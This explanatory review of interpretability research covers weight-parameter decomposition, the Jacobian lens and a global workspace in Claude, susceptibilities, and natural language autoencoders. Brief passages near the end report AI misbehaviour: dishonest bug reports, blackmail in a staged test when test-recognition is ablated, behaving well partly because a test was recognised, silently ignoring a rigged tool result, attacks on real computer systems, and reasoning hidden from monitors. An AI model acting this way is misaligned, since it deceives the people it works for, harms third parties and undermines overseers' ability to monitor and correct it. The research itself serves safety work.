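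Each component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components took a thousand times the memory. The method also worked only within a narrow range of settings, partly because researchers had to guess k in advance, and it relied on gradient estimates, which can be badly wrong. In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed all three problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory. They trained a function to predict which subcomponents an input needs, instead of fixing k, and checked its predictions by ablating the other subcomponents by random amounts.

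The stochastic method succeeded on harder toy networks, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied it to a toy version of the copying task and to parts of GPT-2 small. On whole language models, however, random ablation missed serious errors. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues added a search for the most damaging ablations and decomposed all the attention and MLP weights of a small language model.

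### How the 2026 method works

For each weight matrix W, the method learns pairs of vectors U_c and V_c such that

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the sum leaves out. Given an activation x, subcomponent c adds (V_c · x) U_c to the matrix's output. V_c is therefore the direction that the subcomponent reads from, and U_c is the direction it writes to. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. Unlike a transcoder, the decomposition keeps the model's own nonlinearities, and every selection of subcomponents is a possible setting of the original weights.

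A second network predicts a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent at every token position. A value of 1 means that the output depends on the subcomponent, and 0 means that the model should manage without it. To test these predictions, training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.3, the mask can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1, and if g is 0, anywhere from 0 to 1. Δ always has an importance of 0. The masked model should still give nearly the same output as the original. Training measures the difference with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

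Training uses two kinds of r. Some values are random, while an adversarial search adjusts others step by step to increase the divergence. The complete loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under the most damaging masks found |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents |
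| Frequency | The sum of gᵖ log₂(1 + F), where F is the subcomponent's total gᵖ over the batch |
| Remainder | The squared size of Δ |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the importance term closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

Bushnaq and colleagues added the frequency term because some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, one when the activation pointed along V_c and another when it pointed the opposite way. Suppose all importances are 0 or 1 and such a subcomponent matters at 50 positions in a batch, 25 for each function. Splitting it in two leaves the importance term at 50 but lowers the frequency term from 50 log₂ 51 ≈ 284 to 2 × 25 log₂ 26 ≈ 235, so training now favours the split.

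The network that predicts the importances is large and unexplained. Going by its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about 19 times the number of weights it helps to explain. To predict importances at a given position, it uses the tokens after that position as well as those before it. The subcomponents are fixed once training ends, but researchers still rely on this network's predictions to identify which ones matter on a particular text.

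### Why joint removal is a weak test

The easiest way to check the importances would be to remove every subcomponent with an importance of 0 at once and see whether the output changes. Subcomponents that cancel each other would pass this test. Suppose that A adds 3 to the score of some token and B subtracts 3:

| Mask of A | Mask of B | Combined effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
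| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

Removing both components leaves the output unchanged, so the joint test would count both as unimportant. But removing only one changes the output, because each offsets the other. Both therefore count as important if the output has to stay the same under every combination of masks.

Random masks would quickly reveal a single large pair like this, but they can miss the combined effect of many small contributions. Suppose 50 subcomponents each add 0.1 to the score and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically shift the score by about 0.3, while the worst combination shifts it by 5. An adversarial search can find combinations that random sampling would almost never hit.

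The same example shows how an adversarial search can be too strict. In a network with superposition, unused circuits may each add a little noise to the output, and this noise mostly cancels. A search could keep all the noise with one sign and remove the rest, making the unused circuits look important. To stop the search from exploiting the noise in a single text, Bushnaq and colleagues make it use the same values of r for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition.

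### A language model in 10,000 subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They left out the matrices that translate between tokens and vectors and decomposed the other 24, which have 28 million parameters. They began training the decomposition with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. About 205 of these (2%) had nonzero importance at any one position.

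In a test of how coherent each subcomponent is, a language model was given several texts on which the subcomponent matters and one on which it doesn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, provided that importances below 0.1 were counted as zero.

The decomposition reproduces the model better with some masks than with others. The table gives the loss on new text and the share of training compute recovered, the measure Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. Only the first row includes Δ.

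| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the important subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as it did after an eighth or less of its training. The figure for GPT-4 was about 10%, where an autoencoder replaced the activations of only one layer. The two models are very different, so the comparison is rough, but a loss of this size across a whole network is not unusually bad.

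The decomposition is much less robust to a longer adversarial search. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore make the predictions far worse than uniform guessing. Part of this may be harmless noise, but Bushnaq and colleagues believe much greater robustness is possible.

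### Comparison with transcoders

One test measured how much the loss rose when all four MLP layers were replaced at once with either subcomponents or transcoders. At the same sparsity, subcomponents raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did, whether sparsity was measured by active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer or active parameters. This comparison favours the subcomponents, because they are trained to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to match the output of each MLP layer.

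Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also trained transcoders to preserve the final output. They did this under two conditions. Each transcoder could read the residual stream of the original model, or it could read the stream as altered by the transcoders before it. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and for subcomponents:

| Method | Under its training condition | Under the other condition |
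|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on the altered stream | as low as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Subcomponents | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

With matched objectives, the best transcoders outperformed the subcomponents, but only under the conditions they were trained in. A transcoder that works only when earlier transcoders make particular errors has partly learned to correct those errors, which the original MLP never does. This is good evidence that the transcoder isn't mechanistically faithful. The subcomponents' stability is less surprising, because random masking exposes them to similar disturbances during training. A stricter comparison would train the transcoders under a mixture of conditions too.

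Subcomponents have a clearer advantage on feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the starting number of subcomponents across an eightfold range, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one above).

Subcomponents don't split because the output must stay the same whether the unimportant ones are on or off. Suppose that a matrix doubles its input x in every context. A split decomposition could have one subcomponent that doubles x for code and another that doubles it for prose, with a Δ of −2 so that they sum to the original matrix. Using only the important subcomponent gives 2x in both contexts. But on code, the masks of the prose subcomponent and Δ can take any value from 0 to 1, so the output can be anything from 0 to 4x. The split decomposition therefore fails the requirement, whereas a single subcomponent for all contexts would meet it.

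They also matched units between small and large versions of each method by the similarity of their output directions. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in the large version, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents. This is weaker evidence, because subcomponents from different training runs often have no close match. Across random seeds, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its best match was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained in the usual way and 0.44 when trained on the final output.

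Avoiding splitting therefore doesn't make a decomposition unique. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Even if they are right, a map of the model's parts would differ after another training run.

### Attention behaviours spread over several heads

Transcoders leave attention aside, and Kamath and colleagues explained attention scores one head at a time. Subcomponents of the query and key matrices cover all the heads in a layer at once. For each head, the attention score is a sum over pairs of a query subcomponent q and a key subcomponent k:

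score = Σ (V_q · x_query) (U_qᵀ R U_k) (V_k · x_key)

U_q and U_k are the parts of the write directions that belong to this head, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. The middle factor depends only on the weights and this distance, so it shows how far back a pair of subcomponents makes each head attend.

In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are important on nearly every token. They interact strongly at short distances in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating other query subcomponents had almost no effect. Several heads share this computation, although researchers often attribute it to a single "previous token head" and one head in the layer fits that description best.

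The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair makes heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, some much further back than others.

Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually becomes important only if "it" or "there" came earlier, as in "there is". Two subcomponents on the key side respond to "it" and "there", and without them the query has little to match. The detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for these last two behaviours comes mostly from the weights and example texts, so it is weaker than the ablation evidence for the first.

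### A traced circuit and an edit by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs from subcomponents. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, they optimised a new set of importances for it alone and estimated the connections with gradients.

The graph has two main routes. In one, attention in the last layer carries the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost". Ablating a single subcomponent on this route changed the model's top prediction to "his". The other route detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns.

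The size of the circuit depends heavily on the test. With adversarial masks, the graph has 150 subcomponents. When the researchers required only that the selected subcomponents produce "her" by themselves, six were enough. These six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the model's own, and also worked after "The lady lost". But when an adversarial search chose the masks of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005.

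The six can produce the answer, but they leave out the parts that normally suppress other answers. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same fault, because most methods for finding circuits don't test against adversarial ablation.

The larger graph may contain some subcomponents that matter only because the search exploited noise. The researchers used only one prompt, so they couldn't make the search use the same masks on many texts, although they did restrict it to subcomponents that were already important on that prompt. Adversarial masks still lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443, so the graph is also incomplete.

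A second prompt gives better evidence that testing whether the rest of a graph suffices can miss subcomponents the model needs, because it includes an ablation of the full model. The model has to close an angle bracket, and it gives the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention output subcomponents in the second layer from the model cut this to 0.015. But when the researchers removed the same subcomponents from the graph and ran only the rest of it, the probability stayed close to 1.

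They also edited the model by hand. One subcomponent in the third layer's MLP is important mainly on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Compared with this edit, LoRA fine-tuning on 10 examples had fewer side effects on the text around emoticons but more on other text. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on both.

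The researchers had chosen emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them. The edit is therefore good evidence that this subcomponent does what its label suggests, but not that hand edits are generally better than fine-tuning. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, instead fine-tuned the same model through selected subcomponents. Its results improved when training changed just the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German.

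### Decomposing one ability at a time

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) uses less by decomposing only the mechanisms the model uses on a chosen set of texts. On these texts, the subcomponents must reproduce the model's output even when an adversarial search ablates Δ. On all other text, Δ stays fully on, so it can absorb every mechanism the model doesn't use on the chosen texts.

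They tried this on the 67-million-parameter model with CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. This decomposition had 1,638 subcomponents and took about 7% of the compute of the full one. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, compared with 2 or more on every other language. Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

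Vigouroux and Sharkey then targeted two lines of Python in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. The lines were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". Ablating the subcomponents specific to one line removed the model's completion of that line and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged. When they decomposed the model using only the two lines, without other text or Δ, the subcomponents still reproduced the completions, but ablating them caused widespread damage on other text.

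They also swapped the write directions of two subcomponents, one specific to each line. The edited model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". They tried this with two pairs, and both swaps worked. Training never optimises for such swaps, so their success is stronger evidence of mechanistic faithfulness than the ablations are. Short memorised phrases are an easy case, though. Vigouroux and Sharkey also caution that if the model has several redundant mechanisms for a task, some may end up in Δ.

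Targeting makes larger models easier to study by leaving most of the model undivided, so it suits editing and circuit tracing better than mapping functional organisation. In a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers who developed the full decomposition call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Vigouroux and Sharkey are more cautious because the largest current models are several orders of magnitude bigger and have no known answers against which to check a decomposition.

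### Combining explanations of single texts

The strict test of importance is also meant to let researchers combine explanations of different texts. Say one set of subcomponents, S₁, explains the output on one text, and another, S₂, explains it on a second. If unimportant subcomponents really can be on or off without changing the output, a model with all the subcomponents in S₁ and S₂ gives the right output on both texts. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that researchers could keep adding texts until they had explained a narrow task, such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model. Transcoder graphs can't be combined like this, because each one is specific to its own prompt.

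Without the requirement, a decomposition could be a lookup table, with a separate component for every training text that gives the right output on that text and is switched off on all others. Each explanation would be short and accurate, but together they would reveal nothing about how the model works. Adding a second component would also usually spoil the output of the first.

The argument is convincing if the decomposition is robust enough, but nobody knows how robust it must be. Using all the subcomponents together works almost by construction, since they add up to nearly the original weights. Random combinations work moderately well, and the worst combinations fail completely. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a practical standard: the decomposition should withstand the combinations that people are likely to use. Combinations that explain real texts are probably much safer than those an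 adversarial search finds. Researchers could check this by merging the sets of subcomponents for more and more texts and measuring how the output changes.

Even a successful merger would only identify the subcomponents that matter, not show how each one's activity follows from that of earlier ones. An MLP's neurons lie between its two weight matrices and let many subcomponents interact nonlinearly. By a rough measure, many of the strongest interactions occur within groups of related subcomponents or involve the few that are almost always active. If this result is confirmed, researchers could study an MLP in blocks of related subcomponents, but Bushnaq and colleagues call it very preliminary.

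They find the groups by looking for the shortest description of which subcomponents matter where. With k groups, the cost is

Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i),

where s_i is the number of positions at which any member of group i is important and r_i is the number of subcomponents in it. Naming an active group takes log₂ k bits, and α sets the cost of having to inspect all its members. Merging helps if the members are usually important together. For example, with 10,000 groups and α = 10, merging two equally common subcomponents lowers the cost if each is important in more than about 60% of the cases where the other is.

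One of the resulting groups contains subcomponents from the attention value matrices of the second and third layers, all of which respond to opening angle brackets. But Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used the groups because most subcomponents were already interpretable individually. They also did not tune α carefully, and groups from different training runs had an average similarity of only 0.32.

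The method compares importances only at the same token position, so it can miss units whose parts act at different positions, such as the query and key subcomponents of a copying mechanism. Because the groups depend on what is active together, some may also just reflect the subject of the text, like the lobes in Gemma 2 2B.

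## Can a network's overall organisation be measured directly?

Dividing a network into latents, neurons or subcomponents of the weights gives researchers a long list of parts, and they then have to work out how those parts fit together. Some researchers instead look directly for large-scale structure, such as a division of labour between layers or a channel that many parts share, by changing something and measuring how the network responds.

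In the most extensive attempt so far to measure a network's overall organisation directly, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude has something like a global workspace (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). According to global workspace theory, an influential account of the brain, many specialised processes run separately, and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. In this account, people can report information and reason with it only if it is in the workspace.

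### Reading activations as words

Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for information that the model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, averages the effect of a layer's activation on later outputs:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions where t′ is at or after t. The matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ changes the final-layer residual stream on average. Combining J_ℓ with the matrix that produces token scores gives one lens direction for each token in the vocabulary. Comparing an activation with these directions gives a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

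Averaging over contexts matters because the effects in a single prompt reflect both what an activation represents and what the model uses it for in that prompt. Suppose increasing some part of the activation raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every context. It also raises the score of "8" by 3 in the one context in a hundred where the question is about legs. The average effects are 1 and 0.03, so the lens identifies this part as "spider".

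Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the lens requires no training, and its directions come with labels. The lens has more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough of them could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore consider only combinations of a few lens directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. They call the set of these combinations the J-space. The part of an activation inside the J-space is the combination closest to that activation, and the part outside is the rest. The part inside never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained.

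### Inside and outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues replace one concept with another by swapping an activation's coordinates along two lens directions. If the coordinates are 3 for "Soccer" and 0.5 for "Rugby", they become 0.5 and 3, and the rest of the activation stays the same. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, it chose soccer, but after the swap it answered "Rugby".

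To test whether directions outside the J-space would work just as well, the researchers built a vector for each concept by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, so they rescaled both parts to the same size before swapping. They ran a similar test on two-step questions, such as how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, where they swapped the unstated middle step (spider).

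| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: target in the top five outputs | Two-step question: target is the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | about 0% | 6% |

The results in the first column follow partly from the definition, because the lens selects directions that make the model say certain words. The two-step questions are more informative, because swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6 even though Claude never says "spider". Swapping the middle step also took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" swap worked only because that direction contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth. The last row suggests that the part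 outside the J-space affects the answer mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

If the J-space is a shared format, the same swap should also work for many different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 such tests, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. Swaps failed most often when the lens barely detected the original concept, so the model may have represented those concepts in a way that the lens misses.

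### What works without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Both tasks depend on the passage's language, but Claude used the J-space to identify that language only when naming an author.

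The same pattern appeared in the line-breaking task from the earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. While Claude continued a text with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for a line's length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The J-space therefore misses the curve along which the model tracks the count when it breaks lines, which learned latents helped researchers find.

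To suppress the J-space more generally, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position over a range of layers. They spared the directions for words the model was already likely to say next. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification were hardly affected. Claude still wrote fluently, but its translations, summaries and sonnets scored below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance in mathematics fell less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

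Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive ablation "automatic", but they can't predict which tasks will survive. If "automatic" only means that a task survives ablation, calling a task automatic doesn't explain why it survives. The Spanish passages are better evidence of a real division because the tasks being compared need the same fact.

A training experiment provides further support. If the model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should also change how it acts when not asked. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when interrupted during a task, then tested it without interruptions on reporting software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect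 on the original model. In a second test of deception, the same kind of ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

### Three bands of layers and a shared channel

The J-space seems to act as a workspace only in the middle of the network. Gurnee and colleagues found that in about the first 38% of the network's depth, the lens mostly lists meaningless words. From there to about 92%, it lists abstract concepts that often persist over several tokens, and in the last few layers, it mostly lists the next token.

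These boundaries were measured with the lens, which might fail in early layers because they are so far from the output. A test without the lens supports the first boundary. The researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of the input vectors for two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to one country as the blend changed, then switched abruptly to the other, much as activations did between weekdays in Llama.

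Gurnee and colleagues also measured how widely the network uses the J-space. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, while it amplified the output directions of ordinary neurons about as much as random ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from or write to J-space patterns as do so with ordinary patterns. Some of this is expected, because the lens selects directions that the output is sensitive to, and much of that sensitivity passes through later MLPs.

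Attention heads provide more specific evidence. The researchers used the weights to find the 1% of heads in the middle layers that best copy lens directions from one position to another. Ablating these heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But when the researchers injected a concept into the activations and asked Claude to name it, ablating the selected heads reduced the success rate from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads did not lower it.

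Sparse autoencoders gave similar results. Only a small fraction of latents had directions close to the J-space, and most of the others dealt with syntax and other low-level processing. MLPs amplified the latents closest to the J-space most strongly. In the early part of the workspace, they amplified these latents even more than they amplified the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some latents may capture the workspace better than the lens does, because a latent doesn't have to represent a single token.

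The lens's most obvious limit is that it can only show single tokens. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, and some concepts may not appear at all. The lens also doesn't show how the model connects the words it lists, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". Some lists make no sense, and nobody has explained how information enters the J-space. The study identifies a channel between parts of the network, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the network divides into separate modules, as global workspace theory assumes for the brain.

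### How close is the comparison with the brain?

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, discussed the study with Anthropic's researchers before its release. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the study a landmark and see close parallels in limited capacity, broad connections and the division between flexible and automatic processing. Their praise carries somewhat less weight because the study supports their own theory, but they also list several differences.

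In the brain, information either enters the workspace suddenly and completely or does not enter at all. Dehaene and Naccache initially found no evidence of this in Claude. The experiment with blended country names, which Anthropic added later, partly addressed this objection. Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in mind. But many of the 25 are related words for one idea, and when Claude read a list of unrelated words, only one or two of those words were present at any single layer.

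Other differences are harder to resolve. The theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons in the brain, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same residual stream that carries everything else, so researchers can't remove it as a separate part. The brain also sustains its workspace through feedback loops. A transformer has none within a single forward pass, although later layers and newly generated tokens might partly play the same role.

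At Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude could deliberately avoid a word. They gave it a passage that implied France and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Ablating "France" in the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Ablating it in the late layers made Claude less likely to say "France" on both tasks. The workspace therefore seems to have different functions in its early and late layers.

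### Small changes to the training data

A second way to measure organisation starts from the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how each part of a model would respond if some kind of text became slightly more common in training. They call this response a susceptibility. They don't have to retrain the model to estimate it. They instead make many small random changes to the weights, favouring ones that keep the loss low, and compute

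χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L).

Here L is the average loss, φ_C is the rise in L when only the weights of part C change, and ℓ_xy is the loss on token y after text x. The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together.

Suppose two random changes to an attention head raise the average loss by 0.1 and 0.3. They raise the loss on one token by 0.2 and 0.6, which gives χ = −0.01. They lower the loss on another token by 0.1 and 0.3, which gives χ = 0.02. The head helps predict the first token and makes the second harder to predict. In practice, Baker and colleagues subtract the average over all tokens before they interpret the sign.

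Susceptibilities were measured in a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, but no MLPs. The results were put in a table with a row for each sampled token and a column for each head. The main patterns of variation in this table separated heads that continue repeated sequences from heads that predict common short phrases. Earlier work had already identified these groups, so the result mainly validates the method.

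A single pattern explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. If that pattern mostly reflects a response that all heads share, the differences between heads lie in the small remainder. Susceptibilities correlated very little with the effects of ablating heads, so they measure something different from ablation, and researchers can't easily use ablation to confirm them.

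Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped tokens instead of heads. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, linked tokens that produced similar responses across its attention heads, and searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group. They found 510 groups. One contains the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, and another contains words such as "thus" and "therefore". Full stops fall into different groups depending on whether they mark a decimal or the end of a sentence.

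Tokens could fall into the same group just because they follow similar patterns in the text. The lobes of co-firing latents have the same weakness. However, the theory predicts that a pattern produces a group only if the model has learned to respond to it. Some evidence supports this. Gordon and colleagues report that, in a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, responses to patterns such as repeated sequences were small at the start of training and then grew quickly.

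Half of the 510 groups matched a latent in sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M. Gordon and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods recover similar structure. But the comparison is between two different models, and the unmatched half could be structure that autoencoders miss or groups that mean little. The groups stayed fairly distinct in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they aren't limited to the smallest model. They describe which texts a model treats alike but not how its attention heads work together, and all of these models are very small by current standards.

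### Localisers borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) applied this procedure, known as a functional localiser, to 18 language models. Ablating the units that responded more strongly to sentences severely damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while ablating the same number of random units did not. Localisers for reasoning and for understanding other people's beliefs found specialised units in some models but not in others.

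The ablations show that the selected units matter, but not that they form a separate language system. Units that respond strongly to sentences may simply be more active than random ones, so a better control would match the two sets for activity. Models do almost every task through language, so damage to language will affect reasoning too. To show specialisation, researchers would need to find units whose removal harms reasoning but leaves language intact, and others whose removal has the opposite effect.

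The result also depends on what counts as a unit. Single coordinates of the residual stream, for example, have no special meaning. Researchers must choose a localiser's contrast in advance, so they can use it to test for a function they already have in mind but not to discover an unfamiliar one.

### Describing activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders replace the list of latents with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One receives an activation h and writes a text z about it. The other receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error

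‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The second copy learns from this error directly. The first learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards texts that lead to better reconstructions.

Low reconstruction error doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries of the text that produced each activation, after which the reconstruction explains 30–40% of the variance. Further training raises this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affects the reconstruction, so the descriptions don't seem to contain much hidden code.

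Editing a description can also change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and Claude gave odd numbers more often. The second result is stronger evidence because the edit didn't mention the numbers Claude chose.

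The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often correct, as were claims that recurred at several nearby tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text, but they have no such check for claims about the model's internal reasoning. A high share of explained variance doesn't confirm those claims either. The J-space holds at most a tenth of the variance but carries most of the effect in two-step reasoning, so a description could in principle reconstruct an activation well and still omit what matters most.

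A description also doesn't show how the model computed an activation or what later layers do with it. In one test, Opus 4.6 used a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. To check this, the researchers needed sparse autoencoder latents to trace the connections, so they built an attribution graph from them. In the graph, latents for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

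In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes training a model to describe what happens between two layers instead of what one activation contains. The description would still only summarise the computation, without identifying separate parts that researchers could ablate.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents readable text as an advantage over sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, whose outputs still need expert interpretation. Readability has become more important to Anthropic as it uses interpretability to investigate its own models. For example, the Jacobian lens helped explain why Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in a staged test. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This fits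 the earlier finding that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests.

On 3 December 2026, a year after Google DeepMind made a similar decision, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing main goal. That goal was to fully understand networks by breaking them down into interpretable components and explaining how these interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

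One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who monitor only its written reasoning could miss more. Anthropic also increasingly needs to find out why a model misbehaved, including in recent incidents where Claude attacked real computer systems.

The change was based on what the team judged would be useful soon, and it doesn't show that a full decomposition is impossible. But Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translations, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
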